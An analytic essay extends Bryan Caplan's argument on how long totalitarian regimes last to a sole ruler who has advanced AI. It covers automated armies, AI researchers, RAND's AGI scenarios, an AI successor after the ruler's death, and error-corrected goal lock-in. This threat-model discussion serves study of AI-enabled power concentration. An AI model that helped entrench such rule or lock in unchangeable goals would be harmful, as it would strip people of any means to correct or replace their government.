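Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes, which use terror and an official ideology to turn people into willing servants of the state, are inherently short-lived. The main ones did not last long, but he admits that there are few cases to learn from, since the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc basically counts as one.

Caplan thinks hardship did not bring these regimes down. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were very secure while millions of people starved. Later leaders softened the regimes. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands, and Mikhail Gorbachev began reforms that got out of control. In Caplan's view, they did this mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials saw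 this best because they were the most likely to have contact with the outside world.

A regime can keep its future leaders from comparing it with freer countries by cutting off foreign contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it cannot borrow foreign ideas, and its economy and science stagnate. After some generations its neighbours may be so far ahead that they can remove it at little risk to themselves. Caplan thinks only a regime without free neighbours can avoid choosing between exposing possible successors to the outside world and falling behind it. A totalitarian world government could stagnate for ever, because nobody could overtake it and its officials would have nothing better to compare it with.

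On this argument, free neighbours undermine a ruler just by being prosperous, even if none of them wants that ruler gone. If Caplan is right, ruling indefinitely takes something close to a worldwide monopoly, but ruling for life does not, since Stalin and Mao did so without one.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. Much of this 250-fold difference arises because he asked about a world government, which can hardly exist while there are as many countries as now. The 0.1% is therefore almost no evidence of how long a single totalitarian country could last beside free neighbours.

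The two closed countries Caplan names, Albania and North Korea, are a better test, and their outcomes differed. Albania's communists lost power in the early 1990s, a few years after the death of their long-time leader Enver Hoxha and soon after communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. North Korea's Kim family has ruled since 1948 and is on its third leader, although the country is far poorer than South Korea. North Korea has tested nuclear weapons since 2006, so nobody can now remove its government at little risk, however far the country falls behind. China's support has also helped the government survive. One country's survival for less than eighty years is weak evidence about centuries, but it suggests that nuclear weapons can prevent the last step of Caplan's argument.

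Advanced AI could bring that last step much sooner for a ruler without nuclear weapons. Suppose a closed country and its open neighbour start with equal economies that grow by 1% and 3% a year. The neighbour's economy would be twice as large after about 35 years. If advanced AI raised the two growth rates to 10% and 30%, it would be twice as large after about four years and four times as large after about eight. By Lanchester's rule, an army four times as large is sixteen times as strong, so closing the borders could leave such a ruler defenceless within a decade.

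### Orwell's three superstates

Caplan also describes how totalitarian rule might last without a world government. His example is George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which three totalitarian superstates control the earth's surface and are always at war. None of them has a worldwide monopoly, yet all three regimes last. Orwell writes that they "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn". Their officials cannot envy life abroad, because it is just as miserable there. Each state only has to keep up with others that are also stagnating, and the war helps to keep the ruling parties zealous.

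If this could work, a ruler would not need to dominate the other AI powers, as long as all of them had similar regimes. But that would be hard to keep up for long, because one state might become free and make the others look bad. Caplan notes that this risk grows with the number of countries. Suppose each state has an independent 0.5% chance of becoming free each year.

| Number of states | Chance that none is free after 50 years | After 100 years |
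|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 61% |
| 3 | 47% | 22% |
| 10 | 8% | Under 1% |

The 0.5% is invented, but a small yearly risk always adds up faster when there are more states. The real world is also far from Orwell's starting point, since the research institute V-Dem counts 91 democracies, about half of the countries it covers, according to 80,000 Hours.

Two of the superstates could also join forces against the third. If each has 10,000 machines of equal quality, the attackers have 20,000. Under Lanchester's rule they are four times as strong as the defender and would win with about 17,300 machines left. To hold them off, the defender's machines would have to be four times as effective on home ground. Orwell makes each superstate too strong for the other two to conquer. In reality, nuclear weapons might protect a state in this way, as might the advantage in ground war that James Fearon expects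 AI to give defenders. Each attacker would also have to consider that victory would leave it facing the other with no third state to turn to.

Stagnation may be the hardest condition to keep up. Oceania can get by with very little science because its enemies do little too. With advanced AI, a ruler could restart research in a few data centres without giving any scientist more freedom. The other two rulers would know this, and that whoever pulled far enough ahead might take over the rest. They could all agree to stop research and inspect one another's data centres, but each would have a strong reason to cheat. The three would therefore probably race, and one of them might win.

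Popular zeal for war would matter much less to a ruler whose soldiers and officials were machines. The ruling parties in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* need people to believe in the war because people fight it and run the state. A ruler who didn't depend on people for this could do without their belief, and so without a war to sustain it.

### Whether a ruler still has to put up with independent people

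States that compete in weapons need people who can invent them, and such people tend to form their own political views. The physicist Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. The government had depended on scientists like him for decades before it banished him to a provincial city in 1980.

However, dictators have got a lot from their scientists by force. Caplan points out that Stalin built nuclear weapons very quickly by making them the Soviet economy's top priority. Caplan thinks totalitarian methods work well for goals that a state can reach by mobilising resources. Stalin also knew from Hiroshima that the bomb worked, and his spies had obtained American designs. Copying a rival's proven weapon takes less original thought than inventing something new.

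If AI could do research as well as people, the ruler would not need scientists for either job. The ruler would also escape much of Caplan's dilemma, because AI could read every foreign scientific paper and no future leader would have to study abroad or meet a foreigner. The country could close its borders and still take in foreign ideas. This is probably the most important change AI makes to Caplan's argument, in which closing the borders meant falling behind.

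Until AI can do this, competition works against one-person rule. Seva Gunitsky has argued that the engineers who maintain a ruler's AI are hard to replace. Losing them would do the most harm to a ruler in a close race with a foreign power, and arresting half of them for disloyalty would help the rival. Such arrests would do Maren less harm, because her country could not build a frontier model even with all its engineers. She relies on foreign developers to publish their models, and needs only enough experts to check and run them.

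A ruler with strong rivals also has to avoid terrible decisions. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and that Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Caplan blames the concentration of power, which let one person's quirks decide the fate of millions, and fear, which discouraged people from reporting bad news because it sounded disloyal. AI advisers would have no careers or families to protect, so they might report bad news more readily. But the ruler would decide how to train them, and one who punished ministers for being frank might also retrain AIs for it. Nobody could stop the ruler from ignoring even excellent advice. Someone who ruled the whole world could survive many such mistakes, but a single one might be enough to bring down a ruler with nuclear-armed neighbours.

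### Whether life abroad still matters

On the night of 9 November 1989, crowds of East Germans came to the Berlin border crossings, wanting to cross to the West because life was better there. The guards opened the gates because nobody gave them a clear order and they did not want to shoot, whereas armed machines would have followed whatever order they already had.

Automated forces would therefore make it safer for a ruler to let people know that they could live better elsewhere. But Caplan thinks the comparison mattered most because it made high officials, rather than crowds, lose faith in their own system. A ruler who replaced the officials with machines would protect the regime from this too. The only people whose opinions could still change the regime would be the ruler, the heir, and any technicians the ruler still needed.

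Life abroad may also look less attractive by comparison than it did under Stalin's successors. Caplan distinguishes totalitarian regimes from authoritarian ones, which are dictatorships that do not try to remake their people. Many authoritarian regimes provide reasonable prosperity, so their people and officials find life abroad only mildly demoralising. These regimes can therefore stay open enough to keep up with other countries, and he notes that they have been quite durable. A sole ruler with advanced AI would have little reason to remake the people, since the regime would not need their labour or enthusiasm. If machines made the country rich, the ruler could also keep them fairly comfortable at little cost, but nothing would oblige the ruler to do so once there was no coalition left to please.

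Emigration would matter less as well. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because it was losing too many workers. A ruler who did not need workers could leave the border open and welcome the departure of discontented people. Exiles would still pose some risk, because they can persuade foreign governments to act and offer them an alternative government to support. But a ruler could reduce that risk by letting most people go and stopping the few with a following from leaving.

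### When the ruler dies

Even if machines protected the regime from everyone else, a human heir could still end it. One-person rule increases this danger because an heir would have no colleagues to stop them. In the Soviet Union, other leading communists removed Khrushchev peacefully and stopped public discussion of the party's mistakes. Caplan argues that the Politburo, the party's top committee, could have avoided the collapse under Gorbachev by considering only hard-line candidates for leader. But if Maren's heir decided to hold elections and ordered the machines to obey the winner, nobody in the country could prevent it.

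Suppose each ruler reigns for thirty years and each heir has a 20% chance of giving up one-person rule. The chance that it survives ten successions, or about three centuries, is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Contact with free countries may raise the 20%, but not reliably. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, yet he has kept his family's system going.

Caplan thought brain scans or genetic tests might help solve the problem by keeping secret doubters out of the party, and life-extending drugs could make successions rare. He expected better surveillance of the public to help much less, because twentieth-century regimes had already controlled their dissidents. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he summed up the technological danger as anything that helps with succession.

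His chapter mentions AI only in a footnote and does not discuss the possibility that a machine could be the successor. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours suggests that a ruler could give an AI full control of the army, the surveillance system and the country's cyber defences, and direct it to pursue the same goals after the ruler's death. This would no longer be one-person rule, since no living person would be in charge, though life might change little for the people under it.

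### Which world the ruler would live in

All these pressures depend on how many states have advanced AI and how evenly matched they are. The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight possible scenarios. The team interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and chose the scenarios for their possible impact rather than their likelihood. None of the six in the table is about one-person rule, so the table's last column is an inference.

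| Scenario | What happens | What it could mean for a sole ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The United States and its allies deny AI chips to their adversaries and pull ahead | A ruler outside the coalition grows weaker |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China develop roughly equal AGI and compete for influence | A ruler of either is hard to remove, and a weaker ruler can look for a patron |
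| The Wild Frontier | AGI is cheap and spreads to many states, companies and criminals | Opponents at home have strong AI too |
| The Corked Bottle | A serious AI accident leads to a treaty limiting AGI, which both powers evade | Automated forces take longer to arrive |
| The New '90s | The United States leads by more than a year and decides who gets access | Foreign rulers depend on Washington, and a ruler of the United States has no equal |
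| Authoritarian Advantage | China leads and offers surveillance technology and computing power to other countries | The tools of one-person rule are easy to obtain |

The other two scenarios are an "AGI coup" that weakens both the United States and its adversaries, and a war that halts AGI development.

Cold War 2 comes closest to a lasting balance. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI remains so expensive in this scenario that only large companies and states can build it. The high cost would also help a ruler at home, because opponents without large data centres could not match the regime's AI. In the Wild Frontier, cheap AGI gives the ruler many more foreign rivals and makes a national monopoly much harder to keep. A sole ruler of an AI power may therefore be more secure in a world with few such powers than in one with many.

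In Cold War 2, both sides deploy automated drones, ships, submarines and cyber weapons, and a miscalculation could start a war that neither wants. Pavel and colleagues add that the rivalry leaves little room for the two countries to cooperate on safety. A ruler in this world could be safe from foreign plots and still lose everything in an accidental war.

Authoritarian Advantage reverses Caplan's comparison, describing a China whose AI replaces low-skilled workers and finds dissidents with near-perfect accuracy while the United States struggles with unemployment, disinformation and unrest. If free countries handled advanced AI badly, officials and heirs in a one-person state would have less reason to envy them. Caplan's argument depends on free societies remaining visibly richer and happier, as they were in the twentieth century. That could change if advanced AI made a country's wealth depend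 much less on its people.

### What permanent rule would take

80,000 Hours thinks a totalitarian regime would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world to last for centuries, either by conquest or by taking control of a great power or a future world government. It would then have to eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home, and political and social change. 80,000 Hours thinks taking over a great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, since the ruler could oppress many people and influence important global decisions without conquering anyone else. Such a regime would need more than Maren's national monopoly but, at least at the start, less than a worldwide one.

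80,000 Hours puts the chance of such a regime arising over roughly the next century at below 1%, in a calculation it calls highly simplified. It gives a dictator who tries to entrench power, in a world where that is technically possible, about a 5% chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. Anyone who thinks rival powers would tolerate the ruler instead has reason to raise that figure.

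According to Caplan, Nick Bostrom suggested in *What is a Singleton?* that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or another technology to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought it highly implausible that the first country could keep its monopoly long enough to do this, given modern communications. Today's leads in AI, of several months, support his view, but they might become a poor guide if AI began to speed up its own development.

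80,000 Hours describes *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, as the most extensive discussion of whether a ruler could use AI to entrench long-term control. Lock-in here means fixing a regime or a set of goals so firmly that nothing later changes it. Digital error correction is one technique that could keep a machine's goals constant. In a simple version, the regime stores several copies of the goals, compares them regularly, and replaces any copy that disagrees with the majority.

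Suppose each copy has a 1% chance every year of becoming corrupted. A single copy would almost certainly fail within a thousand years. With five copies that the regime compares once a year, the goals are lost only if at least three copies fail in the same year:

10 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.00001

This is about one chance in 100,000 each year, or about 1% over a thousand years. No royal family or ruling party has come near a risk that low.

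However, the calculation covers only accidental errors, and foreign powers would attack on purpose. If an intruder altered three of the five copies in the same way, the system would treat the other two as faulty and replace them with the altered version, so error correction would spread the intruder's goals. The regime could keep the copies in separate, well-guarded places, but it would have to keep defending them against attackers whose AI kept improving.

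Rivals that built better AI every year would also force the dead ruler's machines to adopt new models, or else become easy to defeat. Each new model would be a kind of successor, and someone or something would have to check that it had the same goals as the old one. If the regime replaced its model once a year, and each replacement had a 1% chance of altering the goals unnoticed, the original goals would have about a 37% chance of surviving a century. A regime with no rivals could avoid this risk by running the same model forever.
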